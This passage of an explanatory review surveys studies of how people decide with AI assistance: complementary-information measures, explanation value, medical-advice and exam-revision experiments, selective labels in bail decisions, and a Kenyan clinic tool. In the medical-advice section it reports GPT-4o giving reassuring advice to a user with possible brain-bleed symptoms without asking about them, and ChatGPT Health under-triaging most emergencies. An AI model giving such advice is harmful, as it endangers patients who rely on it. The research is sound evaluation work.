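People who copied the model would have reached 65%, so most of its information never got into their final answers. The method also shows which features people overlooked. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved people's first answers more than knowing the model's predictions, which suggests that they could benefit from learning to look for flickering.

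### Attributing the gain to single cases

Complementary information is an average, and a model may add a lot in some cases and nothing in others. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate the gain for each possible output. In the clinic, a flag from model D saves 11 units over 25 flagged patients, or 0.44 per patient. When the model doesn't flag a patient, the doctor gains nothing, because the lack of a flag never changes the best action.

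They then divide this gain among the model's inputs by adapting SHAP, a common way of explaining predictions. SHAP adds a model's inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each input its average effect on the prediction. The new method, ILIV-SHAP, gives each input its average effect on the complementary value of the prediction instead. With $m$ inputs, the score of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{A\not\ni i}\frac{|A|!\,(m-|A|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[W(A\cup\{i\})-W(A)\big].$$

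Here $A$ is a set of inputs that excludes $i$. $W(A)$ is how much an ideal user who knows the person's decision would gain, in cases like this one, from the model's prediction using only the inputs in $A$. For example, if people already take a house's age into account, age can have a large effect on the predicted price but a small ILIV-SHAP score.

### The house-price experiment

The researchers tested both ideas with 421 people recruited online in the United States. Each person guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six facts about each house, then revised the guesses after seeing a model's prediction. Participants earned 3 dollars plus a bonus based on their squared error. The researchers labelled two of the facts, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that people could not easily use them.

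One model used all six facts, with noise added to reduce its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could interpret. Their average errors were almost the same, at 14.3% and 14.5% of the price, but the six-fact model had more complementary information (4.6 percentage points of error against 2.0). The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the models and to one of three displays: the prediction alone, the prediction with SHAP values, or both of these with highlights on the facts with high ILIV-SHAP scores. The table shows how much people's average error fell, in percentage points of the price.

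| | No explanation | SHAP | SHAP and ILIV-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-fact model | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four-fact model | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the six-fact model, the new highlights reduced error by about one point more than SHAP alone (p = 0.002). With the four-fact model, people who saw the highlights improved least. Highlights may draw people's attention to a model whose output adds little to what they already know.

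The evidence that complementary information identifies the better model is weak. Averaged over the displays, error fell by 6.24 points with the six-fact model and 5.96 with the four-fact model. The difference was not significant (p = 0.555 after correction for multiple tests), though the paper presents it as support for its hypothesis. Without the new highlights, the four-fact model did slightly better. The tests also treat each person's 12 guesses as independent, but one person's guesses tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably larger, even for the result on highlights.

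An analysis of older data is somewhat more favourable. It covers 1,088 people who made yes-or-no judgements in four tasks before and after seeing an AI's confidence.

| Task | Complementary information | Fall in people's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.037 |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.034 |

The tasks are in the same order in both columns, except that the last two are reversed. Four tasks are too few to establish a general relation. In each task, people's error fell by much less than the complementary information would have allowed.

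### What an explanation could be worth

Developers often judge explanations by how faithfully they describe a model or how understandable people find them. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, judge them by their effect on decisions. Let $X$ be the facts available in each case, and let $B_1$ and $B_0$ be people's average payoffs with and without the explanation. The paper separates three quantities:

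| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| The most an explanation could be worth | $R(X)-R(\varnothing)$ |
| The part that people's decisions do not already capture | $R(X)-R(H)$ |
| The measured effect of showing it | $B_1-B_0$ |

$R(\varnothing)$ is the best payoff possible without information about the individual case. The maximum doesn't depend on the explanation, so a developer can calculate it before designing one. If the maximum is small, using the facts better would hardly improve anyone's decisions.

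An explanation derived only from a model's inputs and prediction adds no information to them, so an ideal user who has both learns nothing from it. An ideal user who has all the inputs doesn't need the prediction either. Real people can't extract everything from the inputs, so explanations and predictions can still help them.

The researchers reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the available value. Highlighting influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7 points. Much of the gain therefore probably came from something other than the explanations' content, such as closer reading.

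In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Nearly all the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's decisions already captured, and their measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. The researchers argue that their calculation would have predicted this failure, which is plausible, but they made it after the results were known. They recommend first testing people without explanations, then choosing the explanation that adds most to their decisions.

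In a third demonstration, auditors had to tell whether a language model was trained on toxic comments, using explanations that described features of the model's internal activity. Three features provided nearly all the available information, but the auditors' accuracy kept rising slowly as they saw more, reaching a gain of 4 points with five features. Another language model played the auditors, so the result doesn't show how people would respond.

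### Payoffs, data and private knowledge

All these calculations require assigning a payoff to each outcome. If the clinic's doctor considered a missed illness only as bad as a needless referral, the threshold for referral would be 50% and model D would add nothing, because none of the four groups in the table has a risk that high.

They also need many cases with known outcomes. Model D's gain of 11 depends on three ill patients whom the doctor would have missed. If one of them had been healthy, the gain would have been 1. When the cases are images or text, each one is unique, so an ideal user could memorise every outcome and appear to decide perfectly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman therefore group similar cases, and accept a grouping only if it works almost as well on new cases as on the original ones. Grouping loses detail, so people who see the full images may beat the supposed maximum.

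People may also know things that no dataset records, such as how a patient looks. Evaluators can check for such knowledge by adding people's decisions to the recorded facts. If the benchmark rises, people have information missing from those facts, and $R(X,H)$ should replace $R(X)$ as the maximum.

### An upper limit, not a forecast

The ideal user knows exactly how reliable the model is, which real users rarely do. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person who is unsure of a model's quality can still be certain of gaining from it. In their simplest setting, the person estimates a quantity $\theta$ and has a signal $\phi_H$. Let $\delta$ be the lowest plausible covariance between the model's signal and the truth, and let $\gamma$ be the highest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the model's. A guaranteed gain is possible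 only if

$$\gamma<\delta\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H\mid\theta)}{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_H)}.$$

The fraction is how much of the variation in the person's signal is noise. If the fraction is 20% and $\delta$ is 0.5, then $\gamma$ must be below 0.1. The limit is tighter for better experts, whose signals contain less noise. If the errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, any model known to be informative enough to have a positive $\delta$ can help.

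Byun and Wilder found that the errors of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, since superseded, tended to go in the same direction as people's. The correlation was 0.96 for general forecasting questions and 0.22 for predictions of the results of social science experiments. On the forecasting questions, both people and the model had larger squared errors than if they had always answered 50%, so better forecasters may share fewer errors. Asking the model to reason against the obvious answer lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, but combining its predictions with people's still improved accuracy only slightly.

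Even a model with a lot of complementary information may not help if people can't use its output. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to point out facts in a text that an existing recommendation had missed. They asked 232 people to judge whether chatbot conversations were toxic. The majority view of a larger group counted as the correct answer. Everyone saw a recommendation based on the ratings of one demographic group, and some conversations came with extra help.

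| Extra help | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.8% |
| Direct predictions from a strong model | 48.2% |
| Facts chosen without regard to the recommendation | 48.0% |
| Facts chosen to complement the recommendation | 60.9% |

The direct predictions contained the most information for an ideal user, yet people did no better with them than without extra help. The complementary facts contained no more information but raised accuracy by 11 points, perhaps because people could check them against the conversation.

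## Whether people decide better with the output

To find out what people gain from a model, evaluators measure assisted performance, or how well people decide with the model's output. Two medical experiments published in 2026 had seemingly conflicting results. In one, members of the public who used a language model made no better choices than people who used their ordinary sources, and were worse at recognising what might be wrong. In the other, people with medical training answered more exam questions correctly after reading a model's analysis. The experiments differed in design and in what people had to do with the model.

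### Two experimental designs

In a separate-groups experiment, researchers randomly give the model to some participants and not to others, then compare the groups' average results. Because assignment is random, the difference in averages estimates the model's decision value relative to whatever the control group used. That difference doesn't show whose decisions changed. If 50 out of 100 people decide correctly without the model and 60 out of 100 with it, the model may have helped 10 people and harmed nobody, or helped 30 and harmed 20.

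In an answer-then-revise experiment, each participant answers alone, reads the output and may then revise the answer, so researchers can see every change. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that without a first answer, researchers can't tell whether a person who agreed with the model followed it or had already reached the same conclusion. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them used this design.

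Its weakness is that people sometimes correct themselves just by looking at a question again. Researchers can allow for this by adding a control group that answers twice without seeing any output. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be accuracy before and after reading the output, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the control group's accuracy on its first and second attempts. The effect of the output is then

$$(a_2-a_1)-(r_2-r_1).$$

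If accuracy rises from 46% to 58% with the output and from 46% to 50% without it, the output accounts for 8 of the 12 points.

Asking for a first answer also changes how people use the model. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* counts this as an advantage, because it stops participants from relying on the model without thinking about the case themselves. But as *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) points out, people who use a chatbot as their main source of information may have no first answer to revise. The answer-then-revise design therefore suits a doctor who forms an opinion before checking it with software, while separate groups are more realistic for someone who asks a chatbot what to do about a headache.

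### The Oxford study of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a separate-groups experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema.

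Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same questions directly.

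| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

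On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the model users. At that ratio, if a third of the model users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag.

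The choice of action matters more to a patient, because it determines what care they get. The four groups did about equally well at this, so the models had no detectable decision value compared with the sources people already had. Overall, participants chose correctly in 43% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing, and when wrong they tended to underestimate the urgency. The models could also have helped less on this question, because they chose the best action in only 56.3% of cases when working alone. Even participants who copied those choices exactly would have gained only about 13 percentage points.

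People who used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the information was lost

On average, the three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they read the scenario themselves, and in 68.6% when they talked to a participant. Participants named one in under 34.5% of their final answers. The first drop was about 26 points and the second was at least 34.

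To see how this happened, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person given the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

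Doctors prevent much of this loss by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's vague concern and a description a clinician can use the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the diagnosis eventually accepted in 66 cases after only reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history.

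It isn't always clear whether the user or the model was at fault. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. The model advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages, but only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important sign of this kind of bleeding. The first participant left this out, and the model gave reassuring advice without asking about it.

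Participants also made poor use of the models' suggestions. Model outputs included an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. The scoring method slightly exaggerates the drop in accuracy between the models' suggestions and participants' answers. An answer counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so people who listed fewer conditions had fewer chances to be right.

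One likely reason for the poor choices is that people without medical training can't easily tell good medical answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from three chatbots. The physicians rated some chatbots clearly higher than others, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. Fifteen raters are too few to measure precisely how much the two groups differ.

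### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They compared each model's score on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions with the results of the people who used it. The models scored higher than their users in all 30 combinations of model and scenario for naming conditions, and in 26 of the 30 for choosing an action. Exam scores also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

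The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which read a scenario, talked to one of the three models as the patient, and answered the two questions. Over 300 conversations, these simulated patients chose the best action in 57.3% of cases and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, both well above the real participants' rates.

The simulated patients also behaved much more uniformly than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. On scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, real people scored only two to three points higher for choosing an action and no higher for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise and don't rule out a moderate relation between simulated and real scores. The difference in average scores is clearer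 evidence that a developer who relied on simulated patients would have been too optimistic.

### Revising an answer after reading an analysis

Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) used the answer-then-revise design in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. They recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience and gave each about six multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Participants chose an answer, read an analysis that one of eight models had written in advance, and could then change their answer. Over 939 trials, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

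A change from a wrong answer to the right one is helpful, and the reverse is harmful. The net change is the helpful rate minus the harmful rate, which equals the change in accuracy. The table gives each change as a share of all trials with that model.

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Any change | Helpful | Harmful | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 2.4% | +23.2 |
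| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 93.4% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.0% | +20.0 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 84.5% | 31.2% | 20.0% | 1.2% | +18.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1% | 28.4% | 22.2% | 3.7% | +18.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 81.8% | 25.3% | 14.7% | 2.7% | +12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 50.0% | 30.9% | 15.1% | 6.6% | +8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.1% | 18.0% | 10.7% | 2.7% | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B-DPO | 50.6% | 19.0% | 10.1% | 3.2% | +7.0 |

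Every model had a positive net change, and the more accurate models generally helped more. The harmful rate averaged 2.8% over the eight models. Differences in this rate between individual models mean little because they are based on very few cases. For example, GPT-5.1's percentages match 2 harmful and 21 helpful changes in 82 trials.

The model's analysis sometimes did harm even when its answer was right. Among participants whose first answer was right, 10.3% switched to a wrong answer when the model's answer was wrong, and 5.6% did so when the model's answer was right. In 19 trials, a participant switched to a wrong answer after reading an analysis that reached the right one.

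The study had no control group that answered twice without an analysis, so the 11.8-point gain includes any benefit from reconsidering the question. Participants who started with a wrong answer corrected it in 36.4% of trials when the model was right and in 17.4% (32 corrections) when it was wrong. Some of the people in those 32 trials may have corrected themselves by thinking again, while others may have found a useful fact in an analysis that reached the wrong conclusion. The 17.4% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of reconsidering, but it suggests that the models' analyses didn't produce the whole gain.

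### Why the two results differ

The studies differ mainly in who described the case to the model. Cheng and colleagues gave the models the whole exam question, with every finding and all the answer options, so no user could leave out a detail. The Oxford participants had to pick out the important details from a longer text and put them into their own words.

In the exam study, the models' answers were correct in 65.0% of trials, but participants' final answers were correct in 57.5%, so participants still didn't use some of the models' correct answers. On average, they would have done better by copying the model every time.

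The two studies also differed in their baselines, participants and tasks. The Oxford control group could search the web, while the baseline in the exam study was the participant's own first answer. A model can improve on what someone knows unaided and still be no better than a search engine. The exam participants reported medical training and chose from a short list of answers, whereas the Oxford participants were members of the public who had to name conditions themselves.

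Separate-groups experiments can also find large gains, so the choice of design alone can't explain the gap. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. The students with the model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for the others. For one rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. Medical students probably know better than the public which findings to report and which suggestions to take seriously.

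### The effect of wording

Cheng and colleagues think that the way a model words its analysis can lead people to worse decisions even when its facts are correct. To measure this, they start from the rational benchmark for a reader of the message. Let $R_0$ be the expected payoff without the model, $R_\ell$ the payoff of real people who read a message with wording $\ell$, and $R^*_\ell$ the payoff of an ideal reader of the same message. The value of the information then splits into the part people obtain and the part they lose:

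$$R^*_\ell-R_0=(R_\ell-R_0)+(R^*_\ell-R_\ell).$$

Cheng and colleagues attribute the last term to wording, and call the problem rhetorical misalignment.

Suppose a treatment has a payoff of 10 if it works and −10 if it fails, and not treating has a payoff of 0. A doctor who thinks the treatment works half the time expects a payoff of 0 either way. A model's output then correctly gives a 70% success rate for patients like this one. An ideal reader treats the patient and expects $0.7\times10-0.3\times10=4$. If the output emphasizes the failures and a quarter of doctors decline to treat, the average payoff is 3, which is 1 less than the ideal reader's.

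But some of those doctors might have declined however the report was worded. If a tenth would still decline after reading a plain version, the plain version yields 3.6. The wording then accounts for only 0.6 of the loss, and haste, distrust or misunderstanding for the other 0.4. The term $R^*_\ell-R_\ell$ therefore measures every failure to use the message well. Researchers have to compare two versions of the same facts to isolate the effect of wording.

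The researchers tried to do this with simulated decision-makers. They used Gemini-2.5-Pro to produce a set of facts for each exam question, removed any slanted language, and had each model present the same facts in its own words. DeepSeek-V3.1 then simulated two readers, one instructed to reason by Bayes' rule and the other to show common biases, such as relying too heavily on the first thing it read or giving too much weight to possible losses. With analyses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Bayesian reader was right on 80.1% of questions and the biased reader on 74.0%. For the five largest models, the two readers' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

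The simulation is weak evidence about the effect of wording. If the analyses all contained the same information, an ideal reader should do equally well with each of them, yet the Bayesian reader's accuracy ranged from 74.9% to 93.6%. Either some models dropped or distorted facts, or the simulated reader was far from ideal. In a separate check on 60 problems, the biased reader showed the expected bias in 91% of neutrally worded cases and in 92% to 94% of cases worded to provoke it, so its instructions seem to have mattered much more than the wording.

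The human experiment offers more direct hints. One participant correctly judged that a patient with earwax needed nothing done because the patient could hear well, but changed the answer after the analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. However, the most common pattern in participants' written explanations, found in 58.9% of the cases the researchers classified, was deference to the AI as an expert source, which needn't depend on wording. Participants also wrote these explanations after seeing the correct answer. A firmer test would randomly assign people different wordings of the same facts.

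### How a net gain can hide harm

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they could revise their answer after seeing one from a system built on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, along with passages the system cited from medical texts. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse. The published totals are enough to reconstruct all 736 decisions and follow every kind of change.

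| First answer | Model's answer | Final answer | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 |
| Right | Right | Right | 467 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 |

There were 110 helpful changes and 23 harmful ones, for a net gain of 87 correct answers. The decision value is still negative if a harmful change does more than 4.8 times as much harm as a helpful change does good. For example, if each helpful change had spared a patient a needless referral and each harmful change had missed an illness, the clinic's weights of 1 and 9 would give the physicians a gain of 110 units and a loss of 207. This is only an illustration, because the exam-style questions had no such weights.

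Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that separate good reliance from bad. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people adopt the model's answer when they were wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which they keep their own answer when they were right and the model was wrong. Here they are

$$\frac{110}{110+61}=64.3\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{31}{31+17}=64.6\%.$$

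Ideally, both would be 100%. Someone who always copied the model would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

An older measure, over-reliance, counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice. It would include 61 of the physicians' decisions, although in 44 of them the physician was already wrong before seeing the advice. The newer measures avoid this by leaving out cases in which the person and the model were both right or both wrong. This also excludes the six decisions in which a physician abandoned a right answer that the model had confirmed. Evaluators who use the newer measures should also report the total number of harmful changes.

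Seeing support in the citations helped physicians when the model was right and hurt them when it was wrong. When the model was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer in 76.9% of cases if they thought at least one cited passage supported it, and in 34.0% if they didn't. When the model was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they saw support, and in 23 of 25 if they saw none. These are small numbers, and the physicians judged the support themselves after seeing the model's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously.

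This study, too, had no group that reconsidered without help. But physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers when the model was right, and none of the 44 when the model was also wrong. That suggests reconsidering alone contributed little here, unless wrong advice discouraged physicians from finding the right answer themselves. The physicians also did worse than the model, which was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5%).

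It is uncertain how far such results apply to other users. Participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed were novices, and many did tasks unrelated to their expertise. Across these studies, methods that made people think harder about the advice or offered a second opinion tended to improve reliance. Showing people similar examples or the model's uncertainty had no clear effect.

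### Newer models

The Oxford study used models from 2024, and current ones are much more capable. More recent studies have used different tasks and outcomes, so they test parts of the problem but don't show whether the gap between models and their users has closed.

The best evidence concerns what is lost between user and model. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five chatbots. One, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

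For 517 participants, clinicians checked whether the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one the participant had received from a health professional. The two chatbots that asked standard medical questions listed that diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, and the two that chose their own questions did so in 72.1%, a difference that chance could explain. On average, the four that interviewed the user were 27.6% more accurate than the one that didn't. Developers can therefore get some of the missing information by having the model ask for it. However, the experiment had no group without AI, and it measured the accuracy of the chatbots' diagnoses rather than what people decided to do.

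Models are also getting better at working out what to ask. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 models that had to request clinical information one item at a time. Newer models generally scored higher, but the best, Claude Opus 4.6, reached only 68.1%. The models got their information from a prepared case file, which is easier than getting it from a worried patient.

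*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) is closer to ordinary use. Researchers offered 5,960 US adults either a basic chatbot or one of two structured assistants to help them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured assistants' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient than the basic chatbot's, and their users were more likely to feel prepared. The study didn't measure whether the appointments led to better decisions.

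*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions and no human users. In 52% of the emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. Even a user who described such a case perfectly and followed the advice exactly would have gone to the wrong place or gone too late.

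## Effects on real decisions after deployment

The experiments on assisted performance used cases with known answers, such as exam questions and scripted illnesses. In real work, the decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. Researchers have developed ways around this problem, and have used randomised comparisons to measure how AI affects decisions in an American court and a network of Kenyan clinics.

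### Outcomes that nobody observes

A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions select which outcomes (labels) get into the records. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a small-loans company that D'Amour was advising. The records showed whether borrowers repaid loans that an officer had approved but the AI would have refused. There were no repayment records for applicants the AI would have approved but an officer had refused, because they never received loans.

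Suppose a court randomly divides 200 defendants into two groups of 100. A judge decides the first group's cases without an AI recommendation and the second group's with one. In each group, 24 people would miss their court date if released, and the other 76 would attend.

| | Judge alone | Judge with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Released and missed court | 16 | 9 |
| Released and returned | 64 | 41 |
| Detained, would have missed court (never observed) | 8 | 15 |
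| Detained, would have returned (never observed) | 12 | 35 |
| Errors among people released | 20% | 18% |
| Errors among all defendants | 28% | 44% |

With the AI, the judge detained 30 more people, 23 of whom would have returned to court, and made many more errors overall. In the court's records, however, the error rate appears to fall from 20% to 18%, because the records cover only the people who were released.

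Analysts can try to fill in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. But judges also respond to things that aren't in the record, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information leads to misleading evaluations. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible answers when the judge sees more than the algorithm does. To derive exact answers, it must assume that the recorded facts account for which outcomes are missing.

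### What randomisation can recover

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, solve part of the problem by randomising whether the judge sees the AI recommendation. A court can run this experiment while leaving every decision to the judge.

Random assignment gives both groups, apart from chance, the same share of people who would return if released. The judge either releases each of these people or detains them needlessly. In the example, the judge with AI released 23 fewer of them, so must have needlessly detained 23 more. The court can calculate this difference without knowing how many needless detentions either group had.

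Let $F$ be the share of all defendants who are released and miss court, and $G$ the share who are released and return. Use the subscript 1 for the group with AI and 0 for the group without. If a missed court date counts as a loss of 1 and a needless detention as a loss of $\ell$, the AI changes the expected loss per defendant by

$$(F_1-F_0)-\ell\,(G_1-G_0).$$

In the example, the change in loss is $-0.07+0.23\,\ell$. With equal weights ($\ell=1$), the loss rises by 0.16, which matches the true increase from 28 to 44 errors per 100 defendants. The AI reduces the loss only if $\ell$ is below 0.30, which means a missed court date is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a needless detention. Reversing the formula's sign gives the AI's decision value relative to the unaided judge. D'Amour points out that organisations can calculate this value from two figures that evaluators already use, the share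 of cases approved and the share of all cases that are approved and turn out badly.

The method needs three assumptions:

- Chance decides who sees the recommendation, or the recorded facts fully explain it, and every case could have gone either way.
- The recommendation affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. This would fail if the judge told defendants their scores and they behaved differently as a result.
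- A recommendation in one case doesn't influence the judge's decisions in others.

It needs no assumption about the judge's reasons for releasing or detaining anyone, which is its main advantage over filling in outcomes from records.

Comparing the judge with the AI working alone is harder, because no group of defendants has its cases decided by the AI. Suppose the AI would have released 10 of the 20 people whom the unaided judge detained. The AI would make 10 fewer errors than the judge if all 10 would have returned, and 10 more if none would have, so the difference has a range of 20 errors per 100 defendants. In general, the width of the range is $1+\ell$ times the share of people whom the judge detained and the AI would have released. Combining the two randomised groups can narrow the range, since one group may provide more information about the people who return and the other about those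 who don't.

The method also has a limit that more data can't remove. It counts a detention as correct if the person would have missed court after being released, whether or not detention was the best way to prevent that. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on what would happen under both choices, which is harder to estimate.

### The bail trial

The researchers applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. Cash bail doesn't always lead to detention, because some people pay it. The Public Safety Assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

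The trial randomized whether the judge saw the assessment in each case. In a 2024 preprint, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analyze 1,891 first arrests, using interim data on about 40% of the trial's cases. They present the results as an illustration of the method rather than the trial's final findings.

| | Assessment hidden | Assessment shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and assessment both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
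| Judge and assessment both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Only the assessment chose cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

Judges disagreed with the assessment in 30.1% of cases when they didn't see it and 24.5% when they did, so they paid some attention to it. They set cash bail in 25% of cases without the assessment and 26% with it. Seeing the assessment did not make their decisions significantly more accurate at separating people who would commit a new crime from those who wouldn't, either overall or for men, women, white or non-white defendants.

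Following the assessment alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge's unaided decisions. The difference in releases followed by a new crime was generally not significant. The paper concludes that the assessment alone performs worse than the judge, but this depends on how much each error matters. The data clearly favour the judge only if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the results are ambiguous, including for anyone who considers the new crime worse. The data did not favour the assessment at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

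The ambiguity arises because nobody knows what 89 people would have done if released on signature bonds. The assessment would have given them those bonds, but the unaided judge set cash bail. With equal weights, the records of cases the judge decided unaided alone would leave a range almost 19 percentage points wide. Adding the records of cases where the judge saw the assessment narrows it to less than 15.

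The researchers also asked the language model Llama 3 to decide each case from the information used by the assessment. It too would have set needless cash bail substantially more often than the judge, in every subgroup. Newer models might do better. The same records could provide a range for any of them without a new trial, but couldn't show how judges would respond to its advice.

The best rule the researchers found was to show the assessment only for defendants with a warning for violent crime and fairly high scores for the other two risks. This rule would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point compared with never showing the assessment.

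### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied Penda's AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' work. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

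Whenever an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, the tool sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must read a red alert before continuing but can reject the advice. They don't have to describe the case in a chat, where much of the information went missing in the Oxford study.

Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know about the tool, looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. The table shows results from March onwards, when Penda began coaching officers to use the tool, and compares them with the first month. The error rates are approximate and are calculated from the reductions the researchers report.

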